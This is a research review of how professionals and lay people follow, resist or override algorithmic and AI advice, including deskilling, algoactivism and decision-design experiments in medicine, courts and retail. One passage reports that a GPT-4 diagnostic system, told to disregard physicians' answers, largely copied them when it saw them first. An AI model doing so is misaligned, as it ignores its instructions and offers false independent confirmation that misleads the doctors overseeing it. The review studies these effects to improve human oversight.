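Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies' results differ because they measured skill at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, and may have become less watchful on the days without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any such effect may have worn off. If that is right, the Polish result reflects reduced attention more than lost ability. Reduced attention would still matter in hospitals, where doctors may use AI every day and have to notice what it misses.

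The Norwegian result is not conclusive either. The inexperienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one. AI may help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, although they studied only six doctors.

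Beginners can also learn an AI system's mistakes. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, asked 86 medical students to use a simple rule to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of dark and light cells. In half the versions of the task, more dark cells than light ones meant that the patient was ill. After all the students had practiced the rule, half of them classified 60 images with advice from a simulated AI, and the others worked alone. The AI was right about 50 images and wrong about all ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

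The students with AI made more errors on those ten images than the students without it, as automation bias would predict. They also made more errors on later images of the same kind without the AI, even though they had known the correct rule from the start. The task was artificial, and the students got no feedback that might have corrected them. The later images came immediately after the AI was removed, so the effect may not last.

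Still, this kind of learning could weaken human oversight even if people's general skill stays the same. The lung pathology trial found that a human check adds little when the person and the AI get the same cases wrong. A doctor who has trained with a system and learned to make its mistakes would be least able to correct it in the cases where it makes them.

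## Interviews and observation: why professionals resist algorithms

The usual explanation is that experts override algorithms to keep control of their own work. Records of overrides seldom include the reason, so to check that explanation, researchers have interviewed professionals and spent months watching them work.

### What algoactivism covers

Much of this research draws on a 2020 review by Kellogg and colleagues, which introduced the term algoactivism. They reviewed more than 1,100 articles using an older theory of work, in which employers try to get more value from workers' labor and workers defend their autonomy. In their account, employers use algorithms to control workers in six ways. Employers direct workers by restricting what they can see or do and by recommending actions, evaluate them by recording and rating what they do, and discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others.

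Workers respond in several ways:

- **Refusing to cooperate.** Uber drivers switch off the app in neighborhoods where they don't want to work.
- **Turning the algorithm to their own use.** Some Airbnb hosts prefer long stays but have worked out that declining short-term guests can count against them. They set filters so that these guests never see the listing.
- **Bargaining with clients.** Freelancers ask clients to guarantee a high rating before they agree to a contract.
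- **Organizing.** People who do small online tasks for Amazon Mechanical Turk use a separate site, Turkopticon, to review the employers who post them.
- **Arguing in public.** In 2016, journalists at ProPublica analyzed more than 10,000 defendants' files and accused a risk assessment tool of racial bias.
- **Using contracts and the law.** Drivers at the delivery company UPS won a union agreement that it would not discipline them on tracking data alone.

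Most of these tactics, such as a driver logging off to avoid a long trip, have nothing to do with the accuracy of decisions. Algoactivism affects accuracy mainly when workers ignore or alter recommendations.

One of the review's examples resembles the decisions that doctors and judges make with AI advice. A telecommunications company gave its salespeople recommendations from a machine learning system that could not show them its reasons. The salespeople, whose pay depended on commissions, often disagreed with the system about which customers to approach. They complied only superficially, and the company eventually fired many of them. The review does not report whose choice of customers would have produced more sales, so we can't tell whether these overrides were mistakes.

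### Courts, police and newsrooms

The sociologist Angèle Christin, who co-wrote the review, had earlier compared journalism and criminal justice. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), she observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, then began studying four criminal courts in the United States and France. The newsrooms had software that showed how many people were reading each article, and the courts had tools that estimated a defendant's risk of reoffending or missing a court date.

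In both settings, managers praised the technology more than their staff used it. Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017) identifies three ways professionals limited its effect on their work. They ignored the scores and statistics (foot-dragging), changed the information they entered to get the result they wanted (gaming), or criticized the data and methods openly. A former prosecutor told Christin that "the output is only as good as the input."

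Gaming can hide overrides from the studies of court records in the previous section. Suppose a tool would rate a defendant as high risk, but an official who favors release leaves out a borderline incident, gets a low score and recommends release. The official has overridden the tool, but the record shows the official following its advice.

The journalists' resistance is harder to judge as a decision about whether to follow advice. Traffic figures show what people read, not which stories are accurate or important. A writer who ignores them may be pursuing a different goal, and there is no correct answer to check the choice against.

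Brayne and Christin later compared legal professionals with police officers and found some of the clearest support for the claim that professionals resist algorithms to keep control. People in both groups resented predictive algorithms, partly because they feared losing their skills and being watched more closely by managers. They dragged their feet and obscured data, for example by blocking its collection or producing so much that it became hard to use. Brayne and Christin conclude that the algorithms moved professionals' discretion to less visible parts of the organization, where it is harder to hold anyone accountable.

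Fear of surveillance and distrust of advice are separate reasons to resist an algorithm. A police officer might think that a program predicts crime well but still object to it because it lets a supervisor see where the officer has been, and better predictions would not address that objection.

### A sentencing tool that judges found useless

Judges can also ignore a tool without feeling threatened by it. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. In 2020 the state introduced a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reconviction on a scale from 0 to 18. Age counts heavily, with five points for anyone under 21 and none for anyone over 49.

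The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, and even strong supporters of risk assessment criticized it. Pruss argues that the judges ignored it for organizational reasons, not out of distrust or anxiety about automation. Counties had their own habits about when to order a background report on a defendant, which is the decision the tool was meant to influence. The commission had not informed judges well about the tool. It had also removed the most controversial features after years of criticism, leaving little for judges to use.

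An earlier version showed judges the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The final version showed only "Additional Information" if the risk was low or high, and "NA" if it was in between. A judge who saw "Additional Information" could not tell from the message whether the risk was low or high. A judge who already ordered a report in every case would learn nothing useful from the message.

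Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview, and Pruss thinks those who did probably knew more about such tools than most judges. But the commission's own early analysis also found that the tool had no effect on sentencing. An observer who saw only that judges ignored the tool might have attributed this to professional pride.

### Fashion buyers and 10,000 units of one style

In their review, Kellogg and colleagues describe fashion buyers who adapted an algorithm's recommendations to fit their own experience, and count this as an example of workers refusing to cooperate. A later version of the study they cite, Valentine and Hinds's (2021) *“Rolling Up the Leaf Node” To New Levels of Analysis*, complicates that reading. Valentine and Hinds report ten months of observation at an online clothing retailer they call AlgoCo. Valentine worked there as an unpaid program manager,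 attended meetings and followed a buyer on a purchasing trip.

AlgoCo sent clothes to customers, who could keep or return them. Its data scientists built a tool that recommended how many units of each style to buy in order to raise the "keep rate", which is how often customers kept an item. One buyer found that the tool recommended buying 10,000 units of a single style that she did not think was very good. A data scientist explained that the tool would always put everything into the style with the best keep rate unless someone set it to include some variety.

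The buyers had a reasonable objection. Suppose customers keep one blouse 80% of the time and each of ten others 78% of the time. A program that maximizes the predicted keep rate will order only the first blouse. But the 80% was measured when the company offered many blouses, and it could fall sharply if every customer received the same one.

Another buyer objected when the tool recommended certain trouser styles only in certain leg lengths. She normally bought every length of a style, partly because of how she negotiated with suppliers. The data scientists thought the recommendations might reflect a real pattern, such as short and tall customers preferring different styles. Nobody tested this at the time, and the team changed the tool to fit her practice.

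The team eventually let buyers enter their own requirements, such as a minimum share for a particular style or supplier, and the tool found the best order within those limits. Buyers had broadly adopted the tool by the time Valentine returned a year later. Valentine and Hinds saw little resistance based on professional identity (people's sense of what their job is and what only they should decide) or a wish for autonomy.

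The buyers' judgment did not always have such good support. When AlgoCo divided its women's department into smaller teams, the data scientists wanted to organize them by customers' age, the customer characteristic that best predicted the keep rate. The merchandising executives preferred to organize them by price. One of them did not believe that customers' tastes differed much by age. The executives had authority over the department, so they organized the teams by price without testing whether it would work better.

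Buyers also resisted planning separately for different groups of customers, because they expected it to triple their work for an uncertain benefit. Someone who welcomed the algorithm could object for the same reason.

### Three radiology departments

The effort of using advice matters even more in the most detailed study of professionals working with AI tools. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. Starting in January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours over ten months observing the radiologists, recorded over 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews.

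All three departments used a human-first workflow. All three tools used neural networks and had performed well in published tests, but none gave reasons for its results. In each department, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's judgment in most of the cases the researchers observed.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main images** | Detailed CT scans of the chest | Mammograms | One X-ray of a child's hand |
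| **What the AI showed** | Circles around possible nodules | Shapes marking suspected cancers | An age in years and months, and whether it was normal |
| **Usual response to disagreement** | Investigated it and often changed their diagnosis | Glanced at the marked area and dismissed it | Looked again at the same X-ray and rarely changed their answer |

The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. The AI often marked spots they had already judged harmless, such as old scars. They had to look at these marks for every patient, and after years of doing so, most thought it was not worth the time.

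Rough arithmetic shows why a radiologist might reach this conclusion even if the tool could save lives. Suppose five of 1,000 patients have cancer. The radiologist finds four of the cancers alone, and the AI marks the fifth, along with 1,999 other spots. If each mark takes 30 seconds to check, the radiologist will need nearly 17 hours to find one extra cancer. A hospital might consider that worthwhile, but a radiologist with three minutes per patient does not have the time. The radiologist may also never learn about the cancer the AI would have caught, and so will mostly remember the false alarms.

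The breast radiologists also disregarded the AI when it failed to mark a spot that worried them. One explained that they could not cancel a biopsy just because the software had marked nothing. This policy is sensible if missing a cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary test, but it has drawbacks. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of a spot that the AI had not marked. A colleague examined the new images and judged the spot harmless, so following the AI might have spared the patient the extra visit.

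The bone-age department had seemed ideal for AI. Its radiologists compared X-rays of a child's hand with standard X-rays in a textbook, which they considered simple pattern matching. They were eager to try the tool, which in published tests had agreed with radiologists in more than 95% of cases about whether a child's bone age was normal.

The textbook had one standard image for each year of age, while the AI gave answers such as "11 years 8 months". The radiologists did not know how it could be so precise or which bones it was using, and one said she would be unable to justify such a figure if asked. When the AI disagreed with them, they could only look again at the same X-ray and textbook, which seldom gave them a reason to change their minds. The technology could have produced maps of the areas of the X-ray that influenced each result, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

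### How the lung radiologists resolved disagreements

When the AI gave an unexpected result, radiologists in the lung department investigated by zooming in on the marked area, scrolling through neighboring slices of the scan, adjusting the contrast and comparing older scans. They could often work out what the AI had marked without knowing how it had reached its result, because a blood vessel usually continues from one slice to the next, while a nodule stops abruptly. Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices".

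The tool marked three areas that one radiologist had not identified. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another radiologist quickly recognized two marks as normal parts of the ribs. When the tool stopped working one afternoon, a radiologist who was reluctant to finish a diagnosis without its results put the case aside in the hope of getting them.

Several differences between the departments may explain why only the lung radiologists worked this way. They worried most about overlooking a nodule, which a circle on the scan helps prevent. The breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether a spot they had already seen was dangerous, and a mark without an explanation adds little to that decision. CT scans also contain far more information than one X-ray, so the lung radiologists had more evidence to check the AI against. The breast radiologists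 were also under especially severe time pressure.

Neither seniority nor attitudes to AI seem to explain the difference. Senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways, and all three departments viewed new technology positively. People with similar training and attitudes mostly ignored AI advice in two departments and relied on it in the third, which the usual account does not easily explain. Their sense of responsibility did not account for the difference either. One lung radiologist sounded much like the senior IT staff at the help desk in asking how anyone could trust a machine that much when the doctor was still responsible, but her department regularly used the AI's results.

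The study does not show that the lung radiologists made better diagnoses. The hospital lacked full information about what happened to patients later, and Lebovitz and colleagues say it is unclear whether ignoring the AI led to better or worse treatment. The lung radiologists felt more certain after consulting the AI, but earlier experiments showed that people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Some were especially reassured when neither they nor the AI found a nodule. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the doctor and the AI tend to miss the same nodules.

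All the radiologists spent extra time on the AI's results, even in simple cases. Hospitals often buy such tools to save time, and managers who expect faster work may leave too little time for the checks that made the results useful.

### Who can afford to resist

The radiologists could dismiss an AI result with little risk to their jobs, unlike the salespeople the telecommunications company fired. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, a study of Uber drivers in the journal *Information Systems Research*, criticizes earlier work for assuming that all workers can resist equally well and do so whenever they feel constrained. The study combines computer analysis of texts with close reading to trace how drivers decide what to do.

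In the study's account, drivers repeatedly reassess their situation, look for opportunities and then act. Their options depend on resources that the study groups into algorithm, market and voice. Some drivers practise algoactivism by trying to get better results for themselves within the system, some by distancing themselves from it, and others by confronting it.

If a hospital's nurses follow an AI system's recommendations more often than its doctors do, they may trust the system more, or they may be less able to refuse. In an organization that punishes overrides, staff could follow almost all of the system's advice even if they think it is poor. Some of the difference between novices and experts in workplace data could arise because beginners usually have less power to refuse.

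Warehouse workers have less freedom than most drivers. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, interviewed 16 people who worked in Amazon's warehouses and followed workers' online communities over two years. Scanners and other devices tracked how fast each person worked. The workers resisted with what they called "tricks", which were mostly individual ways of coping with the tracking system. Amazon workers have also resisted collectively, through strikes that other researchers have studied.

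Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks with the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy saw in a factory decades earlier. Machine operators there competed to beat their quotas, which made dull work more bearable but also increased the company's output. An Amazon worker's trick can likewise be both resistance and consent. The systems in this study measured speed rather than advising on a decision, so the study provides no direct evidence about accuracy. But it shows that a worker who departs from what an algorithm expects is not necessarily working against the employer's goals.

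### Protecting territory or exposing bad tools

Researchers can interpret much of this resistance in two ways. Professionals may be protecting their status and their right to decide certain questions, which leaves other people with worse decisions. Or they may know their work well enough to notice when a tool is faulty or leaves out something important.

The fears that Brayne and Christin found among police officers and legal professionals support the idea that professionals protect their territory. The AlgoCo executives' choice of price over age also supports it to some extent. Such discretion can lead to worse decisions than the algorithm's, as it did for most of the bail judges in the previous section, although their records do not show why they overrode it.

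The order for 10,000 units and the uninformative sentencing tool support the idea that resistance exposes bad tools. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, similarly notes that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that make the scores seem less legitimate. The breast radiologists don't fit either reading well, because they mainly lacked the time to check results that were often unhelpful.

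Researchers who watch a professional reject advice can rarely tell whether the professional was right to do so, because they usually don't know whether the advice was correct. Knowing the professional's motives doesn't settle this either, since a judge who resents a risk score may still be right to reject it. In interviews, some people will say a tool is unreliable when they really resist it because it threatens their position. They give the more respectable reason, perhaps without realizing it.

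In research on sentencing in Virginia that Pruss reviews, the same judges' behavior supports both readings. The state's risk assessment tool would have led to longer sentences for young people if judges had followed it, but they systematically departed from its recommendations and avoided some of that harm. The judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than other defendants with the same score. A judge might readily tell an interviewer about showing mercy to the young, but would be much less likely to mention, or even notice, treating Black defendants more harshly.

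## Tests of designs meant to reduce both errors

Organizations can't easily change how their staff feel about algorithms, but they can change when advice appears, what comes with it and who makes the final decision. As the used-car experiment showed, overall accuracy can hide two separate effects of a design: how it changes the share of correct advice that people follow, and how it changes the share of wrong advice that they correct. If the AI's accuracy is p, then

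change in joint accuracy = p × (change in correct advice followed) + (1 − p) × (change in wrong advice corrected)

A warning message might lead people to correct 10 percentage points more of an AI's wrong advice but follow 10 points less of its correct advice. If the AI is right 80% of the time, accuracy would fall by 6 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6). The warning would have made people less compliant without helping them judge the advice. The richer displays in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* made car buyers more compliant, also without helping them judge the advice.

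### Advice before or after a first judgment

Many designers favor a human-first workflow, in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice, hoping that committing to an answer will make them harder to mislead. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this workflow with an AI-first one. In the trial, 70 US physicians each diagnosed up to six patients from written descriptions. One group saw the diagnoses of a specially prompted GPT-4 system before answering. The other first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then saw the system's diagnoses and could revise. In both groups, the system could also compare the physician's reasoning with its own and criticize each diagnosis.

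Graders who did not know where the answers came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps:

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians, then AI | 82% |
| AI, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone (median about 90%) | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only differences of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored about nine points higher. Everett and colleagues did not report scores separately for correct and wrong AI advice, so the trial can't show whether either order made physicians better at rejecting errors. After physicians in the human-first group saw the AI's answer, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12,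 so the advice probably misled some of them.

The trial also revealed a problem with letting the physician go first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them first, and 3% of the time when it had not. The researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answer. A physician who sees such a list may mistake partial copying for independent confirmation. Having the AI answer before it receives the physician's diagnoses would be a sensible precaution.

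Committing to an answer can also make people slower to accept good advice. In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025) used simulated AI systems to compare showing advice from the start with showing it after people had answered. Fourteen radiologists reading knee scans were right 84% of the time when they saw the advice from the start, and 77% when they answered first. Among 44 medical professionals reading electrocardiograms, the figures were 82% and 66%. Order had no significant effect in the dermatology study, so having people answer first is not a dependable way to improve decisions.

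*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, reviews experiments in which people moved further away from incorrect predictions when they had more time. More time also made them more willing to accept advice that came after they had made a first decision. Under time pressure, showing the advice first may balance speed and accuracy better.

Whatever it does for accuracy, human-first still has the advantage of recording what people would have decided alone.

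### Formats of explanation

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), radiologists diagnosed patients more accurately with some kinds of AI explanation than with others. The 101 participants, who averaged almost 14 years of medical experience, each diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Some had no AI, and the rest saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons for each, or step-by-step reasoning toward a single diagnosis.

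| Format | Followed correct diagnoses | Rejected wrong diagnoses | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 81–90% | 69–75% | +5.0 points |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 20–37% | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 70% | +12.2 points |

The rates varied within these ranges depending on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. For the list, following GPT-4 means giving the diagnosis it ranked first. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

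The list made radiologists much more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities look like a complete set, which discourages people from thinking of others.

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists' ability to check it. Radiologists who saw this reasoning did reject wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw the list. They followed correct diagnoses more often than those who saw the short answer, but rejected wrong ones about equally often.

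GPT-4's own accuracy also varied with the format. Its diagnosis was right for 75% of patients in the short answers, 65% in the lists (counting only the first diagnosis) and 80% in the step-by-step reasoning. The set of patients it misdiagnosed therefore differed between formats, and each set had only four to seven patients. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it had no significant advantage among patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists.

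In the dermatology study, language-model explanations made lay people follow more of both the correct and the incorrect advice. They may have differed from radiologists because the advice was harder for them to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. If GPT-4 mentions a mass behind the right eye, a radiologist can check the scan for it. Lay people could not so easily check what a mole's asymmetry meant.

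### Forced reflection

Pilots and surgeons use checklists and planned pauses to interrupt hasty decisions. Designers of AI systems have borrowed this idea, which they call cognitive forcing, to make people stop and think before they can accept advice. The best-known test is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021).

Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The three forcing designs produced similar results, so the researchers combined them. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient:

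| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forced reflection raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the two effects nearly canceled out. People did become somewhat more selective, turning away from wrong advice more than from correct advice. If the effects stayed the same, forced reflection would improve overall accuracy with an AI that was right less than about 80% of the time and reduce it with a more accurate one. On the meals the AI got wrong, people using forced reflection still did much worse than people who had no AI.

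Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by "need for cognition", a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort, and concluded that forced reflection mostly helped those who scored high. This held for the complete decision, which included the replacement ingredient. When the AI was wrong, high scorers' accuracy on the complete decision rose from 2% to 11%, while low scorers' rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be chance. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The worry that forced reflection helps only people who already like to think may therefore be exaggerated.

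Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a related experiment with 1,000 students in Beijing. The students' general willingness to think mattered more to how they used ChatGPT than their wish to check a particular claim did.

Later tests of forced reflection have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a milder approach that shows people only part of an explanation so that they have to finish the reasoning. According to *AI Watchdog*, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

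People also find these designs tiresome. Buçinca's participants rated the systems with forced reflection as more complex, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs most effective against over-reliance often frustrate users most. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mostly tested these designs in single sessions. Any benefit might fade with repeated use if, for example, a doctor who must wait 30 seconds for every scan learns within a week to read email instead of thinking about the scan.

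### Withholding some advice

Forced reflection adds work to every decision. Another approach is to give less advice by having the AI system abstain, or decline to advise, for example when it is unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how abstention affects people's response to the advice they still receive.

The analysis covered 455 people recruited online, who each made eight choices about personal finance, such as which debt to pay off first or which credit card to pick. Each problem had four or five options, two of which were equally good. Participants chose an option, saw a message from the AI, and then kept or changed their answer. They never learned whether they had been right.

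About half of the participants had an AI that advised on every problem. The others read that their AI would advise only when it judged that advice would help. On two of problems 3–6, they saw the message "No advice available." In fact, the researchers withheld advice at random, so that the results would reflect the experience of selective advice rather than any particular rule for giving it. On the last two problems, everyone received advice in the same way, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

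Before the experiment, participants had rated their own financial skill. Wolczynski and colleagues called the top 30% "experts", although nobody checked their qualifications.

| | Advice on every problem | Some advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115): accepted later advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others (340): accepted later advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Self-rated experts: mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
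| Others: mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Withholding some advice made self-rated experts more receptive to the rest and tended to make other people less receptive. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the drop among other people could be due to chance. A test of selective advice on a mixed group of users might show little average effect and miss the gain among self-rated experts.

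The gain from selective advice came mostly from preventing a decline in acceptance. Self-rated experts who received constant advice on problems they had initially got wrong accepted 56.7% of it early in the experiment and 41.4% later. Those who received selective advice accepted 60.6% before the AI first withheld advice and 67.2% afterwards. All of the advice was sound, so the decline was not a reaction to mistakes by the AI.

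Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of dealing with advice. Someone who feels sure of an answer must compare it with the AI's, work out why the two differ and decide which to believe. Doing this for every problem is tiring, so a problem without advice gives the person a rest. Someone who feels unsure finds the problem itself hard, so leaving out the advice gives them no rest. This explanation would also fit the finding that the hospital prescribers who received the most kidney alerts overrode the largest share of them.

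The burden scores are consistent with this account but do not establish it. Participants reported their burden after finishing, so their reports may partly reflect how they had decided to treat the advice. In the researchers' statistical model, reduced burden raised experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, roughly a sixth of the total increase, so most of the effect must have had another cause. The researchers tested several alternatives, including greater confidence in the AI and irritation at being contradicted, and found no support for them.

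Self-rated skill also differed from actual skill. When the researchers sorted people by the accuracy of their first answers, selective advice did not affect the accurate and inaccurate groups differently. A designer using these results would therefore have to ask users how skilled they feel, and might treat a confident beginner as an expert.

The experiment's biggest gap is that the AI never gave bad advice. It could therefore measure the effect on following correct advice but not on correcting wrong advice. Self-rated experts who are fresher and more receptive might examine each recommendation more carefully, or they might accept more errors. A real system that withheld advice when it was unsure would also make fewer errors for people to accept.

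### A second person in place of an adviser

All of these designs depend on one person to judge the AI's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose an arrangement in which nobody has to. They call it a hybrid confirmation tree, and it works as follows:

1. A person and an AI system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
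3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

Suppose that people and the AI are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and that their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 64% of cases. They disagree in another 32%, and the second person picks the right answer in 80% of these, or 25.6% of all cases. The final answer is therefore right in 89.6% of cases, compared with 80% for any of them alone. This requires 320 extra human judgments for every 1,000 cases.

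In practice, errors overlap, so the gains are smaller. Berger and colleagues reanalyzed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. They compared people who had received AI advice with simulated pairs of people who had judged the same cases without it. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person.

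Most of the gain came from using more of the AI's correct answers:

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | One person with AI advice | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer agreed with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer rejected it | 80% | 47% |

By the two-number test, the tree trades one error for the other. People who receive advice mostly stick to their first answer, which is good when the AI is wrong and bad when it is right. A second person has no earlier answer to stick to, but was hardly better at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. These rates give a d′ of about 0.5, compared with 0.4 for people who received advice. The tree still improved accuracy overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. Across all cases, the tree did 10.4 points better when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. With effects of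 that size, it would lose its advantage if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

The benefit did not depend much on expertise, which Berger and colleagues measured as accuracy without AI. The tree improved results over receiving advice by 8 points when the first person was a low performer and by 1.9 points when the first person was a high performer. The second person's skill mattered more. When a high performer broke ties, results on low performers' cases improved by 17 points, but when a low performer broke ties, results were slightly worse than with ordinary advice. An organization with few specialists could therefore have junior staff judge every case first and use the specialists only for disagreements.

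Cabitza and colleagues simulated the same arrangement in four medical studies. It was the most accurate design for knee scans (87%), spinal X-rays (89%, about the same as a human-first workflow) and endoscopy videos (85%). On electrocardiograms it was only 63% accurate, compared with 82% when the advice was shown from the start. Participants in that study were right only 54% of the time alone, so asking a second one to settle a disagreement was little better than choosing at random. Berger and colleagues found the same weakness when people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, a task they did hardly better than chance. In that task, showing people the AI's verdict along with examples or its accuracy sometimes worked better.

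Cabitza and colleagues also devised a chart for choosing among designs. Using it requires measuring people's accuracy without the AI, the AI's accuracy, and how often people respond correctly to the AI's advice. The chart showed which design was most accurate in all four studies, but the researchers took these measurements from the same studies, so it still needs testing on new ones.

Nobody in these simulations knew they were breaking a tie. A senior doctor who knows that a colleague and an AI system disagree may take more care, or may guess which opinion came from which. Some first readers might also become careless if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes.

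### Routing cases and limiting overrides

A less laborious way to divide the work is to send each case to the person or the AI, whichever is more likely to get it right. Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Wilder and colleagues on breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. A program learned which cases pathologists find hard, focused on improving its accuracy on those cases, and learned when to leave a case to a pathologist.

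Routing cases by the AI's confidence alone can increase errors. In the lung pathology trial, all 15 of the AI's errors were among the third of cases (about 219) on which it was least confident, but it was still right on about 93% of that third. Pathologists without AI were right on 83% of all cases, and probably on a smaller share of the difficult ones, so giving them that third to read alone would have led to at least 37 errors instead of 15. A sound rule compares the AI's accuracy on a type of case with people's accuracy on the same type.

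Organizations can also limit overrides, but the usual objection is that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can change its answer. Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested this with 292 people, who chose between predictions from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. They preferred the algorithm 66% of the time, and the option to adjust its prediction raised this preference by 7 percentage points. But the adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, partly because people were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was at its worst.

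One way to limit overrides is to block those with the worst predicted effects, as Zalando's first trial did, but this requires a record of how earlier overrides turned out. In the study of bail judges, neither experience nor a law degree distinguished the judges who overrode well. The study therefore gives little support for letting only senior or better-qualified staff override, which organizations without such a record may be tempted to do.

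### Training and feedback

In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who saw the right answer after each question learned within a few rounds to follow a language model more if it was accurate and less if it was not. But people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and they may never learn whether its advice about a diet or a career was right. The researchers ran a second experiment without feedback, expecting people to adjust less well.

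This kind of learning helps people judge how much to follow advice in general, but it doesn't necessarily help them tell which answers are wrong. Someone who learns that a model is right 90% of the time should follow nearly all of its advice, and will then accept nearly all of its errors.

To better distinguish right advice from wrong, people would need to learn where a system fails, for instance that a program for reading scans tends to mistake old scars for tumors. Little direct evidence shows whether practice with known errors teaches them this. The trial of AI-trained physicians had no untrained group for comparison, and the medical students who learned a faulty AI's errors got no feedback. A useful test would show some trainees a system's typical errors along with the right answers, then measure how often they follow right advice and correct wrong advice on new cases.

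### Choosing a design for a symptom checker and for a clinic

Suppose a health service is building a public symptom checker that tells people to seek emergency care, book an appointment or stay at home. Its users have no medical training and nobody to settle a disagreement with the system. If the checker is right for 90% of users, and they follow its advice 80% of the time when it is right and correct it 20% of the time when it is wrong, they will make the right choice 74% of the time.

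Forcing people to reflect in every case would probably be a mistake. If it had the same effects as in the experiment with meals, the share of right choices would fall to about 71%. But wrongly advising someone to stay at home can be fatal, while wrongly advising them to see a doctor usually wastes an afternoon. The service could therefore interrupt people only before it advises them to stay at home, and show them a short list of warning signs such as chest pain.

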